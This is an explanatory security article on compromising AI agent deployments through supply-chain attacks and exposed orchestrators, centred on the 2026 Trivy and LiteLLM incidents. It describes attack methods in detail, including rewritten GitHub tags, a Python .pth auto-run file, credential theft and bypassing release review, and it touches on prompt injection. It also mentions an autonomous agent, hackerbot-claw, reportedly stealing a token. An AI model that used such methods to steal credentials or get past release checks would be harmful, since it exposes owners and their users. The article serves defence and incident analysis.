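# Supply-chain attacks and misconfigured orchestrators as routes to compromise of AI agent deployments

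## What an AI agent deployment is made of and where its privileges sit

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to take actions, such as reading a mailbox, querying a database, editing code or issuing a refund. To take these actions, it needs credentials from its owner, such as keys, passwords or tokens that let their holder act on another system. Anyone else who obtains those credentials, or gets the agent to use them on their behalf, can do what the agent can do.

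The best-known way to compromise an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads and the model follows it as an instruction. An attacker can also bypass the model and target the many pieces of ordinary software the agent runs on, most of them written by people the owner doesn't know. In a supply-chain attack, a hostile change to one of these pieces can expose everything the agent has access to. Owners also sometimes configure the program that starts their agents badly or leave it open to the internet. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and judged that researchers had covered prompt injection heavily and supply-chain attacks far less. Part of that gap may come from the survey's search method, which mostly left out vendor advisories and conference talks, where companies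 tend to report such incidents.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee of an online shop asks a support agent to find a customer's order and refund it if the parcel is lost. The employee is signed in, so the request carries a session token that identifies the employee. It goes to the orchestrator, the software that starts agents, passes them work and tools, and often stores the credentials they use (Langflow is one example). The orchestrator looks up which tools this agent may use and loads the credentials for those tools.

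Next, the orchestrator calls a model. Many deployments route this call through an AI gateway, a server that forwards requests to many model providers and holds the keys for all of them. LiteLLM is a popular gateway that, according to the identity company Okta, supports more than 2,000 models from over 100 providers. The orchestrator sends a key that the gateway issued, and the gateway replaces it with the provider's key.

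The model has no credentials. It receives text, including descriptions of the available tools, and returns text, in this case a structured request to look up an order by its number. The software around the model controls whether that request runs, and uses its own credentials to run it.

The lookup often runs through an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July 2026 revision of the rules, a server that runs as a local process should take its credentials from its environment. A protected server that the agent reaches over the web gets an access token with every request. Authorization is optional, so an MCP server that accepts requests from anybody still conforms to the protocol.

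The order system checks that the token is valid and returns a response. The response is added to the model's context and the loop starts again, this time with the refund tool and the payment company's key. Chu notes that agent software typically feeds tool results back to the model without marking how far to trust them, which makes prompt injection possible.

That one request used five credentials: the employee's session token, the gateway's key, the model provider's key, the order system's token and the payment key. The employee held only the session token. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, builds its analysis on this split. One party wants the action, a model chooses it, a server holds the key, and an outside service carries it out, often with no information except that the key is valid. They call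 the result authenticated but detached from what the person originally authorized.

Some parts of a deployment are not steps in handling the request. Developers usually build the agent on an agent framework, a programming library for building agents, which they install from a package registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). Installing the framework also installs the libraries it needs, and the libraries those need in turn. Nobody at the shop chose these transitive dependencies, and probably nobody there could list them. An agent may also load skills, which are installable folders of instructions and often scripts. All this code runs somewhere in the deployment, frequently with the same access as the agent.

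### Kinds of credential

An environment variable is a named piece of text that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. A large share of API keys are stored in environment variables. Every library inside the program can read these variables as easily as the program's own code can, so a date-formatting library five levels down the dependency tree can read the same payment key as the code that makes payments.

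A cloud role is a set of permissions that a cloud provider attaches to a machine or a program. The program requests a temporary credential, and the provider issues one because it recognizes where the request comes from, so no key has to be stored in a file. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a security design for agents on Kubernetes, Podala Narasimha (2026) prefers these credentials to static keys because the provider can limit them, replace them automatically and log who used them. A stolen credential soon expires, but an attacker whose code is still running on the machine can keep requesting new ones.

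OAuth tokens let an agent act in someone's account without knowing the password. The person approves a list of permissions, called scopes, and an authorization server issues an access token limited to them. It may also issue a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens, so a thief who steals it keeps access after the original access token expires. Scopes also give only coarse control. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a permission to send email, which doesn't limit the recipient or the task. The MCP rules require a server to check that a token was issued for it and forbid it from passing other tokens along, so a token stolen from one server should fail at another server that follows them.

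A publishing token lets its holder upload a new release of a package to a registry under the package's existing name. It usually belongs to a release pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and publishes software. Unlike the other credentials, such as a database password, the token indirectly gives access to every machine that installs the next release.

Most of these are bearer credentials, so anyone who presents one gets in. Surapani and colleagues write that a service receiving a static API key cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised program. According to Okta, such tokens in loosely managed environments tend to sit in configuration files, last a long time and work from any address. Newer tokens also require the holder to prove control of a separate private key, so a copied token is useless on its own. They don't stop an agent from using its own valid token for the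 wrong purpose.

### Three ways to gain an agent's privileges

An attacker can use a malicious package, a compromised MCP server, or a script inside a skill to run code where it can read the agent's credentials. The code sends copies of the credentials to the attacker, who uses them later from somewhere else. This does not involve the model, so training it to be more careful does not help.

Compromising even a seemingly unimportant component can give an attacker broad access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterpart agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges. The attacker can then change contracts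 and approve payments, and these actions appear in the logs as a trusted agent's normal activity.

With prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker doesn't need to obtain the credential, because the agent uses it for them. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a failure of authorization more than of the model, since the agent acts on text from the least trusted part of the system with the user's authority. Computer scientists have long called this the confused deputy problem. The attacker can do only what the agent's tools allow, and in principle only while the agent is under their influence. How much these limits help depends on the tools. If one of them runs arbitrary commands, the attacker can make the agent reveal its own keys and keep copies of them.

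The remaining way is to command the orchestrator. An outsider can give it jobs exactly as the owner would if its control interface accepts work without a login, or if it has a remote code execution flaw, which lets outsiders run their own commands on the server. The attacker doesn't need to trick a model, because the instructions come through the channel that the agents are supposed to obey. The attacker may also obtain more credentials this way, since an orchestrator often stores them for all the agents it runs.

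The security foundation OWASP (2025) makes related distinctions in its list of the top ten risks for agents, which has separate entries for hijacked goals, abuse of identities and privileges, and supply-chain vulnerabilities. A real attack can involve several of these, but the distinctions still matter for defence because a filter that catches planted instructions will not detect a library reading an environment variable.

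### Reach

Some credentials on the first compromised machine give access to systems that hold other credentials, which give access to further systems. The reach of a compromise is everything an attacker can get to this way. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agent interactions, describes a similar measure from earlier work, which defines the impact of an action as all the resources that the subject performing it can access in a graph of permissions.

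Reach is what mathematicians call a closure, and the procedure for finding it is short:

1. List the credentials that the compromised process can read.
2. Add every system that those credentials open.
3. Add every credential stored in those systems.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new appears.

In symbols, if C₀ is the starting set of credentials, each round computes Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ ∪ holds(opens(Cₙ)), where opens(C) is the set of systems that the credentials in C unlock and holds(S) is the set of credentials inside the systems in S. The set can only grow and there are finitely many credentials, so the procedure always stops.

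In an invented example, a small company runs an AI gateway on one cloud machine. The gateway's process can read six credentials: keys for four model providers, a cloud role, and a publishing token for a package the company maintains. The token is there because somebody once found it convenient to make releases from that machine.

- Round one. The provider keys open four provider accounts. The cloud role opens a file store and a secrets store. The publishing token opens the company's package and, through it, the build server, which installs every new release automatically. That makes eight systems. The secrets store holds a database password and a help-desk token, and the build server holds a deployment key.
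- Round two. Those three credentials open the customer database, the help desk and the production servers. The production servers hold a payment key, along with another copy of the database password.
- Round three. The payment key opens the payment account. Nothing new turns up there, and the procedure stops.

Starting with six credentials on one machine, the attacker has reached ten credentials and twelve other systems. The table shows the effect of moving a credential to a place that neither the gateway nor anything it can reach has access to. The last column counts the customer database, the production servers and the payment account as ten points each and every other system as one.

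| Credentials on the gateway | Credentials in reach | Systems in reach | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 10 | 12 | 39 |
| One provider key removed | 9 | 11 | 38 |
| Cloud role removed | 8 | 9 | 36 |
| Publishing token removed | 7 | 8 | 17 |
| Cloud role and publishing token removed | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The provider keys make up most of the list but matter least, because they don't give an attacker access to anything else, though a thief can still run up a large bill. Removing the cloud role closes the direct path to the customer database, but the attacker can still reach it through the production servers, which keep their own copy of the password. Removing the publishing token, which the gateway never needed, more than halves the weighted total.

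The weighting follows *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026), which defines the impact of a compromise as the total weight of all services reachable from the compromised point. The paper multiplies each starting point's impact by the probability that an attacker compromises that point, and adds up the results. A component that is likely to be compromised should therefore not give an attacker access to much of value.

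An AI gateway fits that rule badly because it updates often, takes in packages from public registries, and exists to hold everyone's keys. Podala Narasimha's design shows how easily this problem arises even with careful planning. It assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent, and moves credentials from the agent to tool servers behind a gateway. This improves protection against prompt injection, but the design also treats the gateway as trusted, so it offers much less protection if the gateway itself is compromised. The paper reports no measurements of how well the design withstands attacks.

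Reach is a rough upper bound. The simple count treats a read-only login like an administrator's, and it does not account for expired tokens, network rules or the chance that somebody notices. The count can also be too low, because whoever lists the credentials may not know about passwords pasted into tickets and chat messages. If outsiders install the company's package, the closure extends to their machines, where the company cannot see it.

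### Malicious, vulnerable and misconfigured

Three kinds of fault can give an attacker initial access, and news reports often confuse them. A malicious component contains code that somebody added to do harm. Installing or running it is enough to carry out the attack, so an owner who has done either has to assume that any credentials it could reach have been stolen. A vulnerable component contains an unintended flaw, which does no harm until an attacker finds it and can reach it. The usual remedy is to install the corrected version. In a misconfiguration, the software works as its makers intended but the owner has set it up unsafely, for example by putting an orchestrator on the public internet with no password. An update may not fix this.

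The remedies can conflict. Pinning a component means fixing its exact version, and ideally the hash of its file, so that new releases are not installed automatically. This protects against a malicious future release, but it also keeps any existing vulnerability in place until somebody changes the pin. One fault can also lead to another. A badly configured release pipeline may leak a publishing token, which an attacker can then use to distribute a malicious component to thousands of other people.

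### Three earlier incidents

Supply-chain attacks are older than AI agents. In 2018 an attacker took over event-stream, a popular npm package. According to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, a newcomer made useful contributions until the original author handed over ownership. The new owner then added a dependency called flatmap-stream, which developers who used event-stream received without choosing it. A version of flatmap-stream carried malicious code. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* reports that the code targeted only the makers of the Copay cryptocurrency wallet and did nothing elsewhere. Inside Copay's app it collected private keys from accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash, and Copay confirmed that it had shipped the code in several versions. The attack exploited people's trust in a package's name, which stayed the same when its owner changed.

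The SolarWinds attackers abused trust in a vendor's build system. They inserted a backdoor into the company's Orion network-management software during the automated build. SolarWinds found that they had never modified its source code repository, so a reviewer reading the source would have seen nothing wrong. The company released the affected versions between March and June 2020. The security firm FireEye showed that the updates carried SolarWinds' digital signature and were available from its own download site. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded them, but SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100. Many of the others had never installed the update or ran it on servers with no internet access.

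An attacker put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, after spending more than two years earning its maintainer's trust. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent in a harmless first patch. Other accounts, probably fakes, then pressed the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control of what he called an unpaid hobby project. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and from March 2023 was making releases. Jia Tan added the backdoor in February 2024, hiding its code in test files and including the script that activated it only in the release archive, not in the public source repository.

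The backdoor targeted a separate program, the remote-login server. Some Linux distributions, including Debian and Fedora, had modified this server to use another library, which in turn loaded the compression code. The attacker could have used that transitive dependency to run commands on affected machines without logging in. Andres Freund, a developer, discovered the backdoor in late March 2024, by which time it had reached pre-release versions of both systems. In a statement that Solar Designer (2024) copied to a security mailing list, Collin confirmed that Jia Tan had built and signed the backdoored archives, so their signatures would have passed verification.

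## LiteLLM, March 2026: a compromised security scanner leads to a compromised AI gateway

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, the AI gateway introduced above, on PyPI. They used the project's publishing token, which they had stolen through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its release pipeline. The token let them publish without changing LiteLLM's source code or finding a flaw in it. Investigators attribute the attack to TeamPCP, a loose criminal group that hides credential-stealing code in software developers' tools. The group can use some of the stolen credentials to publish more malicious software, so one compromised project can lead to several others.

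### A flawed workflow and an incomplete repair

Aqua Security makes Trivy, which searches software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically through GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service.

Anyone can propose a change to a public project on GitHub by opening a pull request, and the project can set scripts, called workflows, to run when someone does. GitHub normally withholds the project's secrets from workflows started by an outsider's pull request. An exception is the trigger pull_request_target, which runs the workflow with the project's own privileges and is useful for chores such as labelling pull requests. But if the workflow also executes something from the pull request, the outsider's commands run with those privileges too. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) advises maintainers to avoid the trigger because it is difficult to use securely.

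Trivy's repository had a workflow with this mistake, and in late February 2026 an attacker used it to steal a personal access token, which lets its holder act as a GitHub user without the password. StepSecurity's *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* (2026) dates the takeover of the repository to 28 February and links it to the name hackerbot-claw. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), hackerbot-claw was an autonomous agent, and TeamPCP later used access that survived the first intrusion. It is unclear how that access passed from hackerbot-claw to TeamPCP.

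Aqua Security disclosed the intrusion on 1 March and rotated its credentials (issued new ones and cancelled the old), but it did not cancel all the old ones at once. According to the vulnerability record in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the rotation took a few days, during which an attacker with one working token could have copied the new secrets as Aqua created them. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) confirms that the attacker kept access through credentials that were still valid. A rotation can fail if a single old credential still gives access to the place where the new ones are stored.

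### The rewritten tags of 19 March

Most pipelines that use somebody else's GitHub action specify its version with a tag. A tag is a label, such as a version number, that points to a commit (a saved state of the code). Anyone with write access to the repository can move a tag to a different commit, although people treat tags as permanent. Nobody can redirect a commit's hash this way, because Git computes it from the commit's contents and history.

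At 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers pointed 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, which runs Trivy inside GitHub Actions, and all seven tags of setup-trivy, which installs it, to their own code. They also used a compromised service account to publish a malicious release of Trivy, version 0.69.4. A project that used one of the moved trivy-action tags received the attackers' code the next time its pipeline ran, even if it had used the same version for years, and the version number did not change.

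The attackers made the substitution hard to see. For each tag, they took the latest genuine code, replaced one script, and copied the author, dates and description from the tag's original commit. Aqua Security found two signs of forgery. The new commits lacked the GitHub signatures that the originals had, and commits dated 2021 or 2022 descended from a commit made in March 2026. GitHub's website also displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags. Aqua suspects that the attackers enabled immutability themselves after changing the tags, to lock the malicious versions in place.

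The replacement script stole credentials before running the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. On GitHub's machines, it searched the memory of the program that manages each job, where secrets are in readable form even if GitHub hides them from the logs. On companies' own machines, it searched more than 50 file locations for keys and passwords.

Aqua said it contained the attack about three hours later, but according to its list of exposure times, the malicious trivy-action was available until 05:40 the next morning. The attackers returned on 22 March, when they published two more malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub (a public store of ready-to-run software) and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Aqua found no sign that they had reached its commercial products, which it builds on separate systems with separate credentials.

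### How the attackers got LiteLLM's publishing token

LiteLLM's pipeline ran on CircleCI, a competitor of GitHub Actions, and installed Trivy without fixing its version, so it picked up the compromised scanner automatically. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives two further causes: the project kept its release credentials as static secrets in environment variables, and every step of the pipeline ran in the same environment. The scanner could therefore read the tokens for publishing to PyPI and two container registries, none of which it needed. The invented company in the previous section made much the same mistake by leaving a publishing token on its gateway.

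Early reports disagreed about how the malicious versions reached PyPI. The threat-intelligence firm CloudSEK wrote that LiteLLM's poisoned build had published them, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says an attacker bypassed the pipeline and uploaded them directly. CloudSEK later told The Hacker News (2026) that the two accounts cover different stages of one attack. The official Python advisory, which Openwall (2026) reproduces, supports this sequence, in which Trivy exposed the token and the attackers then used it to upload the files. LiteLLM's GitHub repository also had no tag for either version, which fits a direct upload. As with SolarWinds, a reviewer who read the public source code would have found nothing wrong.

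### Two versions with different triggers

The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC. They put the malicious code in the file that runs LiteLLM's gateway server. The code ran only when a program imported that file, so having the package installed was not enough to trigger it.

Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. It kept the first trigger and added a file called litellm_init.pth, which ran whenever Python started, whether or not anything used LiteLLM.

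This works because Python, before it runs any program, reads every file ending in .pth in site-packages, the folder where it keeps installed packages. Most lines in these files name another folder where Python should look for code. But Python executes any line that begins with the word "import", and a package's author can put further instructions on the same line. A package can therefore install a file that runs at the start of every Python program in that environment, including programs that never use the package. The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out that a security team could correctly conclude that its application never used LiteLLM and still have lost its credentials.

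### What the malware collected

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the first public analysis, lists what the code gathered:

- environment variables and the files in which developers keep them
- private keys for logging in to other machines over SSH
- credentials for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, both from files and from the local service that issues temporary ones to a cloud machine
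- Kubernetes configurations, database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets

The environment variables often included keys for model providers. The Hacker News reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the code read the variables that usually hold OpenAI and Anthropic keys. The malware encrypted everything it collected and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

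It then tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Programs in a cluster often receive a token for accessing the cluster's control system. If the malware found one, it tried to read the secrets of every application in the cluster and to install a lasting backdoor on each machine by starting a highly privileged program there. An administrator's token would have given the attackers control of the cluster, though one with narrow permissions would have blocked most of these steps.

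The security company Integrity360 calls LiteLLM a "credential aggregator by design". The provider keys it gathers add little to an attacker's reach on their own, as the worked example showed, but the machine running a gateway often also has a cloud role, a database password or a Kubernetes token. That machine handles the traffic of every agent behind the gateway, so someone who controls it can read prompts that contain customer data, and could in principle change a model's reply before the orchestrator acts on it. Nothing in the published descriptions of the March malware suggests that it tried to alter replies.

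The attack missed many gateways because LiteLLM's official Docker image pins its dependencies. The project found that customers who ran that image were not affected. The malicious versions reached people who installed the package from PyPI without pinning a version, on laptops, on build machines and in gateway images they had built themselves. They also reached people who installed other software that depends on LiteLLM. SOCRadar names the agent frameworks CrewAI and DSPy and the coding agent OpenHands among the possible routes.

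### A bug gives the attack away

An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, discovered the attack because a laptop froze. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) includes a timeline and the engineer's conversation with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At 10:58, six minutes after the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.8, the code editor Cursor started one of the company's old MCP servers on the laptop. The tool that launched the server automatically downloaded the server's dependencies, including the newest version of LiteLLM.

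FutureSearch uses LiteLLM in its product, and the project on the engineer's laptop was pinned to an older, safe version, but the MCP server had no such pin. Nobody had decided to install LiteLLM that morning. It was installed through the MCP server, which the engineer had mostly stopped using.

The attackers had made a programming mistake. Their .pth file started a second Python process to steal data, but that process read the same .pth file and started a third, and so on. The laptop had 48 GB of memory and was soon running about 11,000 processes. The engineer forced it to restart at 11:09, which interrupted the backdoor's installation and left only an empty file. SOCRadar reports that the same bug made production servers run out of memory.

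Claude Code at first wrongly attributed the flood of processes to its own normal way of running commands and told the engineer that it was not malware. The engineer kept asking, and at 11:40 the agent found the malicious file among the downloaded packages. At 11:58 it confirmed, in an isolated container, that PyPI was still distributing the file, and the engineer emailed PyPI's security team. FutureSearch published a warning at 12:02. When the community tried to discuss the problem on LiteLLM's GitHub page, hundreds of automated accounts filled the thread with junk, and somebody with the owner's privileges closed it.

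The engineer's account, FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, stresses that the attack did not involve prompt injection or tricking a model. It also cites AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's remark that without the bug, the theft would have gone unnoticed for much longer. That seems right, since the attackers had designed the code to work silently and nothing else about the laptop had aroused suspicion.

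### How long the malicious versions were available

FutureSearch downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI 79 minutes after the first upload, so LiteLLM's statement that the packages were live for about 40 minutes from 10:39 cannot be correct. Many later articles repeat the 40-minute figure.

PyPI's administrators measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. They received the first report after 1 hour and 19 minutes and took another 1 hour and 12 minutes to act on it. PyPI published only these durations, not clock times, but 1 hour and 19 minutes after the 10:39 upload is 11:58, the minute FutureSearch sent its email. That puts the quarantine at about 13:11. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts it at about 13:38, which is why some reports say three hours. PyPI's measurement is the best available because PyPI runs the registry. Anyone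 checking old logs should still use a wider window, and LiteLLM recommends treating every installation up to 16:00 that day as suspect.

This difference affects estimates of the damage. FutureSearch counted 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI counted over 119,000 in the full 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM normally has around 1,700 downloads a minute, or roughly 258,000 over that longer period. Dividing 119,000 by 258,000 gives 46%, in line with PyPI's conclusion that 40–50% of installations were unpinned and fetched the newest version. The calculation assumes that traffic that day was close to the weekly average. Download counts also do not measure the number of victims, because an automated build may download the same package many times a day.

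### The stolen archive

In August 2026 several security companies published analyses of files the attackers had captured. Hudson Rock, which tracks stolen credentials, obtained a 153 GB archive and described it in InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026). CloudSEK analysed about the same number of files, linked them to more than 2,500 organizations, and published a searchable list that includes NVIDIA, Cisco and Siemens. SOCRadar then examined the dates on a set of records for 2,188 organizations.

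| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 433,909 | Files in the archive | InfoStealers |
| 118,829 | Captures from pipeline machines that Hudson Rock could link to a company | InfoStealers |
| 2,488 | Company domains to which those captures belong | InfoStealers |
| 2,188 | Organizations in the dated records | SOCRadar |
| 2,085 | Organizations in those records with captures from before 24 March | SOCRadar |

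The last row conflicts with InfoStealers' account of the archive as the result of companies running the malicious LiteLLM package. Of the 2,188 organizations in SOCRadar's records, 95% were already there before that package existed, and only 103 first appear on 24 March. The earliest capture dates from 18:05 on 19 March, 22 minutes after the attackers rewrote Trivy's tags. Most of the breach that the press attributed to LiteLLM therefore almost certainly came through Trivy.

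This doesn't prove that the LiteLLM compromise did little harm. An organization that lost credentials through Trivy on 20 March could have lost more through LiteLLM four days later. The analysts also identified the files' owners mainly from variables that build systems set, such as the name of a company's code server, so they would have had trouble identifying the owner of files from an ordinary laptop like the one at FutureSearch.

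None of the figures is a count of breached organizations. CloudSEK told The Hacker News that one captured file corresponds roughly to one run of an automated job, and a large company may run thousands of jobs a day. Volkswagen's entry covers 2,242 runs and contains no secrets. Another entry has 3,459 secrets from only six files, and SOCRadar warns that a number like that may only mean that one job printed its entire configuration.

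Ownership is uncertain too. One capture cited by Hudson Rock contained a SiriusXM email address but came from the servers of AdsWizz, a SiriusXM subsidiary. SOCRadar's records rate 56% of the matches as high confidence, but a high rating only identifies whose systems a file came from, not whether the credentials still worked or whether anyone used them. CPO Magazine quotes CloudSEK's warning that its totals describe "reconstructed exposure" and do not prove that every listed organization was compromised. The matching also misses some affected organizations, because many files contain working passwords but nothing to indicate whose they are.

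The archive is better evidence of the kinds of credentials that pipelines expose. In SOCRadar's records, 321 organizations had exposed Amazon cloud keys, 157 OpenAI keys and 55 Docker tokens, some of which may let their holder publish software.

### Confirmed victims

Far fewer organizations have confirmed that attackers got in. Mercor, an AI recruiting company, said the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it and that it had contained unauthorized activity. Hartman (2026), who logged the campaign for the SANS Internet Storm Center, recorded this as the first confirmed disclosure by a victim. Checkmarx, a security software company, said attackers had used credentials from the Trivy compromise to enter its GitHub repositories and publish malicious files.

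The European Commission is the best-documented case. According to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, the attackers used the Trivy compromise to obtain a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts on 19 March. The key also gave them control over other accounts. They took about 91.7 GB of compressed data, and data from at least 29 other EU bodies may be affected. The Commission's security team did not notice the attack until 24 March. CERT-EU has high confidence in the link to Trivy, though part of the evidence is circumstantial. Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026) lists the evidence as the matching date, the type of credential and the Commission's use of a compromised version of the scanner.

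Of these three, only Mercor attributes its breach to LiteLLM. On 27 March the attackers also published malicious versions of a package on PyPI from Telnyx, a telephone-services company. PyPI traces that attack to a token exposed through Trivy as well. This time 3 hours and 42 minutes passed before the quarantine.

### The FBI warning and the arrests

The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), an alert issued on 2 July, warned that criminals working with the group would probably use the stolen credentials long after the theft. Deleting a malicious package does not disable a key that has already been copied, so the FBI told organizations to replace every credential that had been accessible during the attacks. SOCRadar later found a seller on Telegram offering more than 150 GB of data from the campaign.

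Police in Western Australia arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August. At a press conference the next day, the Australian Federal Police estimated that the group's malicious code had potentially compromised more than 1,000 organizations and allowed the theft of over half a million credentials (transcript in ramimac.me, *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement*, 2026). The FBI's representative called one of the men the group's alleged leader. The two face a combined 14 charges.

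It is less clear who attacked LiteLLM. In July, TeamPCP's alleged leader told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that he had stopped committing crimes for the group in March, just before the LiteLLM attack, and that at least one other person had since taken over. He had an obvious motive to distance himself from the attack, but a Google analyst also described TeamPCP to KrebsOnSecurity as a community of individually skilled people with no single operator, and the FBI said it was investigating other suspects in several countries.

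LiteLLM paused new releases until 30 March while Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, examined its systems. It then moved tests, security scans and publishing into separate environments, so that a compromised scanner could no longer read the publishing credentials. It also began replacing permanent tokens with short-lived ones and signing its Docker images so that users can check that a release came from the project.

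## LiteLLM, October 2026: an exposed agent tool leads to a signed malicious release

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's release pipeline built, signed and published a version of the gateway, 1.107.0, that stole users' credentials. In March, attackers had used a stolen publishing token to upload malicious versions. LiteLLM had since changed how it published releases, so the October attackers took over the pipeline instead. They began with a leaked key to an orchestrator, an internal tool the company used to run coding agents.

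LiteLLM published its root-cause analysis two days later. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, set out the full sequence and warned that the company's earlier status posts contained mistakes. In one of those posts, the company said the attackers had probably found a GitHub token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server exposed to the internet. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary on a Korean developers' forum, repeats that explanation because the summary was posted before the correction.

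### A leaked key that nobody revoked

On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to a running copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for agents that work in the cloud and propose code changes as pull requests.

The company noticed quickly and overwrote the commit with a force push, which replaces a branch's published history. Visitors to the repository no longer saw the file. But a force push doesn't delete copies that people have already made, and GitHub usually keeps serving the old commit to anyone who has its hash. The root-cause analysis links to the old commit that way. Automated scanners also watch public repositories for keys, so the owner of a key that was public for even a few minutes should assume that somebody has it.

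LiteLLM recognized that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but it never revoked the master key. That key still worked on 10 October, 136 days later, when an attacker used it to enter the agent platform. It is unclear when the attacker found the key.

### From the agent platform to the whole GitHub organization

The platform needed a GitHub credential to open pull requests. LiteLLM had given it an OAuth token from the GitHub CLI, GitHub's command-line program, which stores a token after a person logs in. The token belonged to the organization owner's account. LiteLLM had not narrowed its permissions or switched to a service account (an account for a program rather than a person), so the agents could change anything in any of the company's repositories, although they only needed to propose changes to some code.

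The attacker copied the token out of the platform. GitHub normally asks an owner to confirm their identity again before certain sensitive actions, but Wang and Jensen explain that GitHub CLI tokens come from a login that has already passed two-factor authentication and don't trigger those checks.

The attacker used the token almost immediately to collect more secrets. According to the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker added commits to throwaway branches in two repositories at 22:11 UTC on 10 October. The commits contained workflows that sent the pipeline's secrets to an outside address. A few minutes later, the attacker deleted the records of both workflow runs.

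Trivy's attackers were outsiders who needed a mistake in a workflow to run their code with the project's privileges. The LiteLLM attacker didn't need one, because GitHub treated the attacker as the owner, and people with write access can normally run workflows on their own branches.

The secrets included GitHub CLI tokens for two engineers with maintainer privileges, along with tokens for several other internal systems. The attacker searched those systems mainly for model provider keys.

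In this incident, an attacker carried out the reach calculation described in the first section. An inventory of what the agent platform could reach would have shown that it was among the company's most sensitive machines.

### Past review and into the release pipeline

Reports describe little activity by the attackers over the next ten days, although somebody registered a lookalike of LiteLLM's domain on 13 October. On the morning of 21 October, the attackers turned to the repository that controls releases, which LiteLLM keeps separate from its main code.

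The attackers wanted the pipeline to fetch its source code from their own repository, which they had named Berri-AI/litellm, one hyphen away from the real BerriAI/litellm. With several stolen identities, they could propose the change under one name and try to approve it under another, so that it would look like ordinary work. This failed because the release repository heavily restricted approvals, and they could not get permission to merge.

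They then used the owner's token to bypass the restrictions, switch them off and push the change directly. The Hacker News reports that this happened between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC. The change had failed review, but the owner's account had permission to turn review off.

A release also needed two people. Normally an authorized engineer starts it, and a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, the company had temporarily allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release between them, because it was making more frequent releases and copying bug fixes into older versions. The attackers started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

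The attack may not have depended on the relaxed rule. Jensen and Wang point out that an owner could have relaxed or removed it anyway. They think the attackers used the engineers' tokens because changing the rule would have left conspicuous entries in the audit log. The attackers could read every repository and may have noticed that the rule had changed, but nothing published shows that they waited for the change.

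The pipeline published the package to PyPI at 11:39 and the Docker images at 11:46. By 11:54 the attackers had deleted the records of the runs.

| Control | Assumption behind it | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the leaked file off GitHub | Nobody had copied the key | Somebody had, and the key still worked |
| Two-factor authentication | Whoever acts as the owner can pass a fresh check | The stolen token did not trigger one |
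| Giving pipeline secrets only to staff | Anyone who can push a branch is a trusted engineer | The attackers pushed branches as the owner |
| Review of changes to the release repository | Nobody who can switch review off is hostile | The attackers switched it off |
| A second approval for each release | Two accounts belong to two people | The attackers held both tokens |
| Letting only the official pipeline publish | The pipeline builds LiteLLM's code | The attackers changed where it fetched the code |
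| Signing | Only genuine releases reach the signing step | The malicious release went through the same steps |
| Docker Hub version tags that nobody can move | An attacker would alter an existing version | The attackers published a new one |

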